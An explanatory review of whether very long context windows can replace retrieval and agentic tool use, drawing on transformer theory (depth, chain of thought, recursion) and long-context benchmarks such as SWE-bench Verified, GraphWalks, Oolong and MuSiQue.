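# Can a Very Long Prompt Replace Retrieval and Tool Use? The Evidence from Documents, Codebases and Databases

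## What it means to replace exploration with one long prompt

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation or an answer. It handles text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once.

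GPT-3.5 and the early versions of GPT-4 had context windows of roughly 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*). Anyone who wanted answers from a shelf of manuals or a large program had to choose which parts to show the model, or let the model search through them piece by piece. Windows now run to a million tokens, so a developer can sometimes put every relevant document, source file or table into the prompt and ask for the answer in one go. The evidence on whether this makes searching unnecessary is easy to misread, because experiments on "long context" put very different things in the prompt.

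### Current context windows

Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context window of 1 million tokens and up to 128,000 tokens of output for all four of the company's current models (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The software directory TrustList, in *GPT-6.2 Astra*, gives the same limits for that model's successor, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. Google Cloud's *Long context* describes a million tokens as standard for Google's models, and 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Argon.

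By Google's conversion rate, a million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 English words. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages (*How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*), so a million would be about 2,500 pages.

Not all of that space is available for documents. The leading models are *reasoning models*, trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, and the working takes up tokens too. 杨 reports that in Gemini 4 Argon, the input, working and answer share one window. A user who fills it with source files leaves no room for the working.

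### Retrieval, tools and agents

*Retrieval* means choosing which pieces of a collection to show the model. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish keyword retrieval, which looks for passages that contain the same or nearly the same terms as the question, from semantic retrieval, which looks for passages with a similar meaning even if the words differ. In its simplest form, retrieval happens once, before the model starts to write, and a single pass can easily miss something the model needs. In one of their examples, the question is what happens if a factory robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when the safety limit is 200. The model needs the definition of the limit, the description of how the robot stops, and the explanation of how the controller handles the two together. A search that returns only one of these passages doesn't give the model enough information to answer.

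A *tool* is something the model can use by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to search, open a file, query a database or run a program. Software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop of this kind: it calls a tool, reads what comes back, decides on the next step and carries on until it judges the task done. The full record of its steps and of what the tools returned is its *trajectory*. The program around the model, which supplies the tools, the instructions and the limits on time or money, is the *harness*. (Many papers call it a scaffold.)

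An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, so the harness matters when interpreting the evidence. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with many extra tools to help, while Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that supplied only screenshots. Better models can evidently manage with simpler harnesses. But even with the minimal harness, Fable 5 worked in a loop, pressing a button, looking at the next screen and choosing again, hundreds or thousands of times. The proposal to answer from one long prompt would remove that loop.

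### Three example tasks

Suppose someone asks what year the railway reached the birthplace of the architect of a certain bridge. Probably no single web page has the answer. An agent searches for the bridge and finds the architect's name, searches for the architect and finds a town, then searches for the town's railway and finds the year. A question like this, whose answer requires several facts that each lead to the next, is called a *multi-hop question*. In the one-prompt version, the model receives the question along with a stack of pages that includes those on the bridge, the architect and the town. It has to make the same connections, but it doesn't have to search for the pages.

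The next task is to fix a bug that a user reported in a Python library, where a function returns the wrong date in leap years. An agent given the library's code repository (the folder that holds all its files) searches for the function's name, opens the file, sees that the function relies on a helper in another file and opens that file too. Then it edits a line, runs the tests, reads the failure message and edits again. The alternative, whole-repository prompting, is to paste the text of every source file and the bug report into one prompt and ask for the corrected lines.

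The last example is a database table in which each row records that one customer referred another. The task is to count everyone a given customer brought in, directly or through a chain of referrals. An agent can query for the customer's own referrals, then for the referrals those people made, and so on until a query returns nothing. It can also write a single *recursive query*, which makes the database apply the same lookup repeatedly to its own results. With one long prompt, the model gets every row of the table as text and has to trace the referrals by reading.

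### Full context, selected context and exploration

Studies of long prompts tend to blur three conditions that differ in how the material reaches the model:

- Under *full context*, the prompt holds the whole environment, meaning every file, table or document, and nobody has selected anything beforehand.
- Under *selected context*, the prompt holds material that a person, an agent or an answer key has already found to be relevant. Researchers usually mix in *distractors*, material that the answer does not need.
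- Under *exploration*, the model starts with the task and little else, and gathers the material itself with tools.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, offer a notation that makes the difference precise. Let $s$ be the whole environment, for example all the files in a repository, and let $s_u$ be the part of it that the task requires. An agent takes actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and receives observations $o_1, o_2, \dots$ in return. After $t$ steps it has seen

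$$o_1 \cup o_2 \cup \dots \cup o_t$$

and, unless it guesses well or remembers the answer from its training, it needs this union to cover $s_u$. A full-context prompt is $s$ itself, so it covers $s_u$ automatically. If $s$ is too big for the window, a smaller version $\tilde{s}$ will do, provided that $s_u \subset \tilde{s}$. Jiang and colleagues describe this as giving up precision for recall: the model sees a lot that it does not need, and in exchange it is less likely to lack something that it does.

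Selected context looks similar because it is also a prompt that contains $s_u$ and other material. But the experimenter usually builds it by adding distractors to $s_u$, so the prompt always contains what the model needs. An agent has to find $s_u$ by searching, and it may fail. If it never opens the file with the faulty helper function, it will not fix the leap-year bug, however well it can program. A model that receives five files, including one that somebody knows is faulty, cannot fail in this way. Its score may be a fair measure of how well it repairs code, but it is not evidence that the search was unnecessary, because somebody had already done the search.

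It matters a good deal who or what selected the material. An answer key gives the most help, because it is compiled with the solution in hand. Material that another agent collected gives less help, but that agent's work then has to be counted too, and if the experimenter keeps only the runs in which the agent succeeded, the sample excludes the cases where searching was hardest. A crude filter with no access to the answer gives the least help. If such a filter took little compute and reliably kept $s_u$, there would be a real case for dropping step-by-step exploration, even though the prompt would not strictly be full context.

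Sometimes the selection is hard to notice. Hamilton and colleagues compared retrieval with long-context prompting, which loads the whole document collection into the prompt. They took their 162 questions from an earlier study of safety training in factories, whose sources included US workplace-safety regulations and technical guidance as well as equipment manuals. To fit the 400,000-token windows of the two small models they tested, they cut the material down to the manuals for the three machines that the questions were about. The long prompt got 73.1% of the answers right, against 65.4% for semantic retrieval. This result is useful for a workshop that owns those three machines, but it is much weaker evidence for a manufacturer with several hundred manuals, where a person or a program would first have to work out which three to load.

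Full context is possible only when the material fits in the window. Jiang and colleagues count multi-hop questions among the tasks that do not inherently require an agent to search for information, and they are right for a fixed collection that fits. They also accept that internet-based environments are far too large to put in a prompt. The largest private codebases are too large as well. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 carried out a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day. If each line averages ten tokens, which is a guess, that code is 500 million tokens long, or about 500 times the current window.

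### Finding, using, and acting

Each of the three tasks breaks down into finding the material, using it, and acting and checking. For the bridge question, finding means getting the right pages, and using means putting the facts together in the right order. There is little to act on, though a careful agent might check the year against another page. For the leap-year bug, finding means locating the faulty helper, and using means working out what is wrong with it. The model then has to change the code and see whether the change works. The referral question falls between the two because it takes no lasting action, but an agent can run a query, notice that the total looks absurd and correct the query.

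Hamilton and colleagues point out that putting the full context in a long prompt moves the job of choosing the evidence into the model, which still has to pick the relevant passages out of a much larger text. The model no longer has to decide what to ask for. This may be a large gain, because an agent that searches for the wrong word can miss a file completely, whereas a model with the file in its prompt has at least a chance of noticing it. It may also be a loss, if models overlook things in the middle of very long texts.

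Acting and checking are harder to move into a prompt. All the files of a repository exist before work on the bug begins, and in this sense Jiang and colleagues are right to call the environment fully observable. But even the longest prompt can't contain the result of running the tests on a particular fix, because that result doesn't exist until someone writes the fix and runs them. A strong model may predict the result well enough to get by, as a good programmer often can, but then the fix goes untested. Jiang and colleagues still do some checking outside the model. They sample eight candidate fixes for each bug, run tests on them and take a majority vote.

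A study can therefore show that a model succeeds at one of these parts without testing the others. An experiment with selected context mainly tests using the information, along with some finding if the model has to pick it out from distractors. Full context also tests finding within the prompt. Only a run in which the model can change something and see the consequences tests acting and checking. How far the results in the following sections carry over to working agents depends first on which of these parts each study tests.

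### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence on code comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 real issues, which are reports of faults or requests for changes, from 12 open-source Python repositories on GitHub. Expert annotators selected the issues from the larger original SWE-bench and checked them. A system receives the text of an issue and the repository, and has to produce a change to the code. The change counts as correct if it passes unit tests, small programs that check whether particular pieces of the code behave as they should. The *resolve rate* is the share of issues for which the change passes.

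This score measures finding, using and acting together. A system that never located the faulty file and one that found it but wrote a bad fix both count as failures, so readers can't tell from the resolve rate alone which step went wrong. They also can't tell how much help the system had, which is why the same benchmark can be used to test full context, selected context and exploration.

The benchmark is also a harder test for full context than it may appear, because its issues are concentrated in large projects. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate that 98% of GitHub repositories fit into 2 million tokens, the window of the Gemini 1.5 Pro model they used, but five of the benchmark's 12 repositories exceed that limit. Those five account for 394 of the 500 issues, so the full repository fits for only 21.2% of issues. When Jiang and colleagues strip out comments, built-in documentation, test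 files and non-Python files, the share rises to 85.0%. For the rest, a model has to drop files based on their names and folders.

In May 2025, Jiang and colleagues expected this difficulty to fade as context windows grew. The current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have windows about half the size of the one Jiang and colleagues used, so at most the same 21.2% of the issues would fit in a prompt today without trimming.

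## What theory says one reading of a prompt can do

### The case for handing over the whole environment

For tasks like SWE-bench Verified, Jiang and colleagues reject most agent designers' assumption that a model starts out seeing only part of its environment and has to look for the rest. In these tasks, an agent that opens files one by one is slowly rebuilding a part of the state $s$ that somebody could have supplied whole. Doing so would also remove a source of failure, because an early mistake in a pipeline with several stages spoils every later stage.

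They write the trimmed version of an oversized state as $\tilde{s} = \mathcal{C}_p(s)$, where $\mathcal{C}_p$ is a compression step and $p$ is the task. What a compressor can safely discard depends on the task. Trimming may take little work for a bug report, since folder names reveal a lot about which files matter. It takes more for a chain of referrals, because nobody can tell which rows matter without following the chain.

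Even if the needed part, $s_u$, is in the prompt, the model still has to work out the answer from it. How much it can work out in one reading depends on how many steps must be done in order.

### Dependent steps in a single pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send the prompt through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can draw information from earlier positions. The top of the stack produces the next token. Independent lookups can happen in the same layer, but a lookup that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later one. For example, a model needs an architect's name before it can look up the architect's birthplace.

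This suggests a limit of roughly one step per layer, but a transformer can do much better by doubling the number of steps it covers at each layer. For example, it can use the referral table to find who stands at the top of a customer's chain of referrers. In one layer, every customer's row can pick up the row of that customer's referrer, so it spans two steps. The next layer combines these two-step links into four-step links, and the layer after that combines those into eight-step links. Ten doublings cover a chain of 1,000 people.

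In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study a task in which the model finds the previous place where a symbol occurred, moves to the symbol that followed it, and repeats this $k$ times. They prove that about $\log_2 k + 2$ layers are enough, and that a transformer of modest width needs a depth of order $\log k$ if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. The transformers they trained on the task showed the same threshold.

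Following links is harder when they branch. *Graph reachability* means deciding whether any path leads from one node of a network to another, and counting everyone below a customer in the referral table is a closely related problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a transformer that solves reachability for $n$ nodes with $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers. This allows up to 128 nodes with 32 layers and 2.1 billion with the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, a limit they call practically unbounded.

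The 2.1 billion figure is misleading for prompts, because the construction also needs $n^3$ blank tokens as working space. For 128 nodes that is 2.1 million tokens, twice the size of a current million-token context window, which has room for only about 100 nodes. Other constructions may need less space, but this one gives no reason to think that a model could trace a large referral table in one reading.

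Results like these show that suitable transformer weights exist, but not that training finds them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes this limit for its own constructions. The evidence on training is mixed. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track a changing state over sequences of up to 1,024 symbols. Each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their shallowest construction, but the models were trained on 100 million examples of that one task. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a small model that reuses its layers learned reachability from examples of one to five hops. It was perfect up to eight hops and fell to chance at ten.

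The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input grows. Most theorists believe that reachability lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. Nobody has even proved that TC⁰ differs from PTIME, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit on single-pass reachability therefore rests on a conjecture, and it concerns inputs that grow without end, not any particular prompt.

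### What written reasoning adds

A reasoning model gets around much of this by writing out its work. Each token it writes involves another pass through all its layers, and it can use the text so far to store intermediate results. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in PTIME if its working can grow polynomially with the input, and can imitate any computer program if its working is unlimited. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that the model stays inside TC⁰ if the number of written steps is only proportional to $\log n$, which is on the order of 20 for a million-token prompt.

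A transformer can also combine depth with writing out its steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with $k$ layers can carry out depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up and tries the next. The model writes down each move, and before every move it checks whether the target lies within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps. With ten layers, it could look 129 steps ahead. This construction is exact, but they note that trained large models appear to search only approximately.

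*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model can draw only a limited amount of information from the text each time it produces a token. Under that assumption, solving reachability requires the model to write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of links in the network. Following a single chain of pointers takes only as many tokens as the chain has steps, however long the input is. For the two referral questions, this means that tracing a customer's referrals to the top of the chain takes few tokens even in a huge table, but counting everyone below that customer may take a number of tokens that grows with the table.

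Tomlinson and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 with networks of up to 101 nodes and about 300 links. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell to chance as the networks grew. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with problem size. They then turned hidden reasoning off again and let the model write out its working in a fixed number of words. Fifty or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 words were enough to restore it.

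A database table of 100,000 rows would fill a million-token prompt at ten tokens a row. If 300 links take between 100 and 200 words, a crude extrapolation suggests that this table would take something like 33,000 to 67,000 words, or perhaps 45,000 to 90,000 tokens. That would fit within the 128,000 tokens that Anthropic's current models can write, but with little room for detours, and every step would have to be right. The extrapolation covers a factor of more than 300 in size, so it is only a guess about scale.

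Sampling many short answers and taking a vote is a poor substitute for one long chain of working. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, prove (again assuming a conjecture about TC⁰) that a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin toss on connectivity problems that one chain of polynomial length can solve. In a simplified model, each written step looks up one node's neighbours, and the task is to decide which of two endpoints is connected to the start, given two separate paths of length $L$. Any method with at most $(L-2)/2$ lookups is right exactly half the time. Their tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, showed the same pattern. Over part of the range, offsetting a small cut in the length of the working required a large increase in the number of votes.

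A single experiment on code repair is consistent with the theory. Jiang and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 of the benchmark's issues with the repository in the prompt, and it fixed 32% of them before any test-based selection. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, it fixed 9%.

### Recursion and the size of the context

A model that writes out the missing steps may overflow its context window. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that recursion can in principle prevent this. Their recursive model has two extra commands. *Call* opens a fresh context for a subproblem, and *return* closes it and passes back only the answer. The model processes one context at a time, and the suspended ones are kept in outside storage.

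Yang and colleagues show that every computable problem breaks down in this way. If a computation takes $T$ steps on an input of length $n$, each context has to hold only the input plus an amount of text proportional to $\log T$. The method is to break the computation into very small questions, such as which symbol a certain memory cell held at step $t$, and to answer each one by making calls about step $t-1$. For a computation of a trillion steps, the step number has only 40 binary digits. An ordinary chain of working can solve only problems whose running time is at most about the square of its context length, so the saving in context is exponential. The calls must be able to nest to any depth, because with a fixed limit the recursive model is no more powerful than one that periodically summarises its own working.

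Several assumptions stand behind the theorem. The transformer is an idealised one with hand-built weights, the active context is at least as long as the input, and the calls may nest exponentially deep. Without a store of earlier answers, the model may also solve the same subproblem again and again. And recursion saves nothing on reading: as Yang and colleagues point out, it doesn't help to find a fact hidden in a long input, because some call still has to have the relevant passage in its context. (Recursive language models, a family of working systems, do split up long inputs.)

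The theorem therefore gives less support to one enormous prompt than it might seem to. It shows that working memory doesn't require a long window, but it does this by bringing back a loop of small steps managed by a program around the model.

The theory also leaves open whether trained models can carry out recursion reliably. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 3 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles recursively. It solved 98% of the easy puzzles, 95% of the medium ones, and 64% of hard ones unlike any in its training. GPT-4o scored 70%, 55% and 49%, but with ordinary prompting and no training on the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about recursion itself. Their test on a 4×4 Go board is fairer, because they trained identical small networks on the same solved positions. The recursive network reproduced the full search on 91.8% of new positions, against 73.4% for the one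 trained on ordinary written reasoning. On searches longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%. Recursion helped a good deal, but the recursive network still failed on most of the longer searches.

### Results that only a run can give

The argument from a fully observable environment is weakest when the answer depends on running a program. A program and its input determine the output, so a prompt that contains both logically implies it. Without tools, though, the model has to simulate the run to find the output. Recursion reduces the context that each step of the simulation needs, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps.

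Tomlinson and colleagues derive a lower bound on the length of the written working. If every algorithm for a problem takes at least $t(n)$ steps, and one pass of a transformer takes about $n^2$, then the working must have at least about $t(n)/n^2$ tokens. Problems can be arbitrarily hard, so some need arbitrarily long working. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak in practice. For a million-token prompt, $n^2$ is a trillion, so the bound does not rule out a single pass for any problem that a computer can solve in fewer than about a trillion steps.

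The practical case against simulation is stronger than the formal one. Running a test suite for a few seconds involves billions of machine operations. A model can usually skip nearly all of them by predicting the outcome from the code. This works when the code behaves as it appears to, but people run tests largely because it sometimes doesn't. In those cases, a model without tools must trace the code line by line or guess, while an agent can run the tests with one short command and read the result. The theory of written reasoning leaves this option out, and Tomlinson and colleagues list tool use among the things their model does not cover.

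Some results can't be derived from the prompt. Whether a fix works may depend on the installed version of a library, the operating system or the current date, none of which appears in the source files. Jiang and colleagues themselves exempt a robot in unfamiliar surroundings and an agent visiting a new website. A search form, for instance, has no results until someone submits it. Databases in daily use are a milder case, because a table pasted into a prompt is a snapshot and rows can change while the model is reasoning about them.

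### Predictions for the experiments

If the theory carries over to trained models, prompt length should matter less than what the question requires. A single lookup should stay easy as the prompt grows. Accuracy should fall with each additional hop when reasoning is off, and much more slowly when the model can reason in writing without a length limit. Longer prompts should still reduce accuracy on questions that involve most of a table, such as counting everyone in a referral tree, because the working they require grows with the input. Accuracy should be lowest on tasks that require predicting what a complicated program or query would return.

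The proofs assume that attention always lands on the right passage. A trained model given a million tokens may miss that passage, and none of these results covers this more basic failure.

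## Tests of how well models use very long prompts

To test whether a trained model finds the right passage, researchers put the answer to a question, or the material for working it out, in a long prompt and then ask the question. The tests differ mainly in how much work is left once the model has found what it needs.

### One passage among unrelated text

The simplest test is the *needle-in-a-haystack* test. The tester inserts one short sentence, such as "The code for the blue locker is 4417", into several hundred pages of unrelated essays and then asks for the code. The score is the share of correct answers, usually across many combinations of prompt length and sentence position.

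*Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that needle tests mostly measure string matching. The needle is unlike the text around it, so a model can answer by picking out the words "blue locker", and recent models score close to the maximum. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 1.5, Google's 2024 model, had a million-token window and near-perfect recall on needle tests. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro fixed only about a third of the bugs in Jiang and colleagues' whole-repository test, so a high needle score is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can repair a program.

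### One of several near-identical passages

MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution, places the target text among similar passages, so it doesn't stand out. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user asks an assistant for short pieces of writing. The user repeats some requests, for example asking eight times for a poem about lighthouses, in between requests for riddles about lighthouses and poems about other things. At the end, the tester asks the model to reproduce the third poem about lighthouses word for word, with a given code in front of it.

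The score runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the answer matches the right poem, and it is 0 if the code is missing. A model that returns the fifth poem instead of the third still gets a little credit, because two poems on one subject share some text. The test isolates the ability to tell similar items apart by their order. A keyword search would return all eight poems, because they match the request equally well and their text doesn't include their number. A lawyer looking for the third of eight drafts of a contract clause faces a similar problem.

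### GraphWalks: following links through a long list

OpenAI introduced GraphWalks in 2025 alongside GPT-4.1. The prompt is a long list of links between nodes with meaningless names, and the model has to follow them. Suppose the list is a1→b2, a1→c3, b2→d4, c3→d4 and d4→e5. In the *parents* version, the question is which nodes point to d4, and the answer is b2 and c3. In the *breadth-first search* version, the question is which nodes lie exactly two links from a1, and the answer is d4. In the referral table, this would mean listing everyone exactly two referrals below a customer.

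The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of returned nodes that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of correct nodes that the model returned):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model that answered "d4 and e5" to the breadth-first question would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives these scores out of 100. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

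| Question and prompt length | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Breadth-first, 256K tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Breadth-first, 1M tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5's results match the theory. Finding a node's parents takes one pass over the list, and the model's score fell only 2.5 points when the list was made four times longer. In a breadth-first search, each step depends on the one before and the set of nodes to follow usually grows, and the score fell 11.7 points. But the prediction that a single lookup stays easy as the prompt grows does not hold for GPT-5.5, whose score fell 31.6 points on parents, slightly more than the 28.3 on breadth-first search. At a million tokens, GPT-5.5 apparently often failed to attend to the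 right entries, which the proofs don't account for, and a better model largely fixed the problem.

Part of the gap between the two companies may come from scoring. The GPT-5.5 figures are OpenAI's own. Anthropic changed two details for the Claude models. When the correct answer is an empty set, the published formula gives 0 to a model that correctly returns nothing, but Anthropic gives 1. Anthropic also reworded the prompt to ask clearly for nodes at exactly a certain depth, not all nodes up to it. Both changes can only help Claude's scores. Outside users also can't repeat the 1M runs, because those prompts exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public service.

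A program of about a dozen lines solves any GraphWalks problem exactly. An agent with a code tool could save the list of links to a file and run that program, which is a better approach than having a model read the list. GraphWalks is still useful as a test because its answers are exact and can't be guessed from general knowledge.

### Oolong: when every entry counts

Oolong has questions that depend on every entry in the prompt, whereas in the tests with needles, poems and links, most of the prompt is irrelevant to the answer. For example, a prompt might list 2,000 customer messages, each with a date and a user number, and the question might be how many are complaints, or whether complaints were more common in March than in April. The messages are unlabelled, so the model has to judge each one and count. Another part of the test uses transcripts of people playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with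 questions such as how often the players rolled certain dice. Answers that are categories or dates have to match exactly, while a wrong count gets partial credit that shrinks as the error grows.

Partial credit makes sense because even an accurate model is likely to make some mistakes over a long prompt. If a model judges each message correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of no mistake in 1,000 messages is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Its count may still be close, since some mistakes cancel out.

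Ordinary tools help less with Oolong than with GraphWalks. A database query can't count complaints if no column says which messages are complaints, and a keyword search misses the customer who writes "third time this month, wonderful". A person or a model has to read every message, so Oolong seems well suited to a long prompt, but the output limit is a problem, as it is for counting a large referral tree. A million-token prompt might hold 20,000 messages of 50 tokens each. If the model spends five tokens on each message, it has to write 100,000 tokens, which is most of what Anthropic's current models can write. A program that passes the messages to a model in batches avoids this limit, and the designers of recursive systems use Oolong to show this.

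### Multi-hop questions

HotpotQA and MuSiQue test chains like the one in the bridge example. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions, each of which requires two Wikipedia articles. In its usual form, the model gets ten paragraphs, two with the facts needed for the answer and eight distractors on related subjects. MuSiQue combines simpler questions into chains of two to four hops, filters out questions a model can answer by a shortcut, and supplies 20 paragraphs. Answers are scored by exact match or word overlap with the reference answer.

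Both sets have weaknesses as tests of long prompts. Their 10 or 20 paragraphs come to a few thousand tokens at most, so testers must add more articles to make a long prompt. The questions also come from Wikipedia, which every large model has seen in training. A model that already knows who designed the bridge can skip the first hop, and testers can't tell from a correct answer whether it did. GraphWalks uses random names, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training.

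### LongBench v2: realistic material with a choice of answers

LongBench v2 uses material most like that in the three example tasks. It has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including single long documents, sets of documents, chat histories, code repositories and large tables. Some questions require the model to learn something from the prompt, such as how to translate a little-known language from a grammar book. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, and guessing among the four options gets 25%.

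A question about a repository might offer four descriptions of a program's error handling, and a model can sometimes rule out the three wrong ones without finding the relevant file. The longest texts don't fit into any current context window from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the tester has to cut them. A model may then answer wrongly only because the cut removed the relevant passage.

### Misleading distractors

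Lee and colleagues measured how much a small amount of unhelpful text harms reasoning models. They ran each of 11 existing tests, including MuSiQue, in four versions. One was the original, and the others added a random document, a random chat history, or a distractor that a language model had written to resemble material for that question. They removed distractors that might help with the answer, which left 2,766 examples per version. The added text was short compared with a million-token window, so the study tests distraction more than length.

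On MuSiQue, the scores were as follows.

| Model | Original | Random document | Random chat | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best original score, and random text had little effect on it, but look-alike text lowered it by 50 points, compared with 13 for DeepSeek-R1. The drop also depended on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, where the problem statement contains everything needed for a solution and a stray document is easier to ignore.

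The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the weakest model in the study, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, and refers to the harmonic mean of its 11 scores. A harmonic mean depends heavily on the lowest values, and one of this model's scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of the same scores fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large drop.

It is also debatable whether a model misled by a look-alike document has failed at reading. If an invented document states that another architect designed the bridge, a model that repeats the claim has read the prompt correctly but relied on the wrong source. The same weakness would cause errors in a company archive full of outdated policies, but it is different from missing a passage.

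Lee and colleagues also ran the models as agents, working in a loop with tools such as a retriever and a calculator. The agents did better than the plain models on the original questions but worse with every kind of distractor. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the agents' tendency to trust whatever is in the context, so that a false lead from an early step carries over into later plans and searches. However, the distractor was in the agent's context whether or not the agent would have retrieved it. An agent that starts with only the question and opens a few well-chosen files may never see such a document, so the experiment doesn't show that gathering information step by step is worse than reading everything at once.

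When distractors were present, accuracy also fell as models wrote more reasoning. This may be partly because models tend to write more on questions they find hard. But a long chain of reasoning that starts from a false document also has more opportunities to build on it. The theory that longer reasoning always gives a model more power does not cover this case, because its proofs assume that everything in the prompt is true. Training can help somewhat. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for picking out the helpful information in noisy prompts, its average score with look-alike distractors rose from 24.6 to 33.4.

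### Reaching the evidence and using it

A wrong answer about a long prompt can mean that the model missed the document it needed, or that it found the document and reasoned badly. To tell these failures apart, Lin and colleagues pooled nine public datasets into a collection of 160,280 documents, about 326 million tokens. They kept 483 of 39,860 candidate questions, each with a list of every document needed to answer it.

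Lin and colleagues put most of their effort into near misses, documents that fit a question except for some detail such as the year or the company name. For each candidate question, they retrieved the most similar documents that were not on the question's list and had a language model check them. They discarded the question if a document contradicted the answer, added the document to the list if it supported the answer, and otherwise kept it as a distractor. Needle tests usually skip this check, so a tester may mark a model wrong for citing a second valid source.

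The researchers then asked the same questions over collections of increasing size. The eight smallest had 64,000 tokens each and covered a single subject. Larger ones mixed the subjects, up to 512,000 tokens. Beyond that, the researchers added unrelated documents until the collection reached 326 million tokens.

The figures for that full collection come only from retrievers, programs that return a list of likely documents. On questions that need several documents, the best retriever had all the needed documents in its top ten results for 80.0% of questions when the collection held 64,000 tokens, 78.8% at 512,000, 58.5% at 30 million and 30.4% at 326 million. Re-sorting the results with a second model raised the 326-million-token figure to 40.0%. Plain keyword search fell from 35.8% to 3.0%.

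A good retriever's performance barely dropped across sizes that fit in a current context window, but dropped sharply at sizes no model can read at once. A long prompt therefore competes with retrieval near its best. Even then, the retriever missed at least one necessary document for a fifth of the multi-document questions. A long prompt that includes every document can't miss one in this way, and an agent can search again when something is missing.

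Language models read collections of up to a million tokens in one prompt and answered the questions directly. Another model, Grok 4, graded the answers from 0 to 5, where 3 means a somewhat incomplete answer with the core information and no errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 3.55 at 64,000 tokens, 3.45 at 256,000 and 3.28 at a million. Grok 4.1 Fast has a context window of 2 million tokens, but its score fell the most over the same range, from 3.45 to 3.01.

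Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.45 points below perfect at 64,000 tokens and 1.72 points below at a million. The sixteenfold increase in length therefore accounts for 0.27 points, about a sixth of the shortfall at a million tokens. The rest may come from hard questions, strict grading or near misses that were in even the smallest collections.

Lin and colleagues planned to measure finding documents separately from answering questions about them. They describe how a language model could name the documents it relied on, which would show whether it had found them. But they scored only retrievers on finding documents and only language models on answering, so their results don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro overlooked documents at a million tokens or found them and drew the wrong conclusion.

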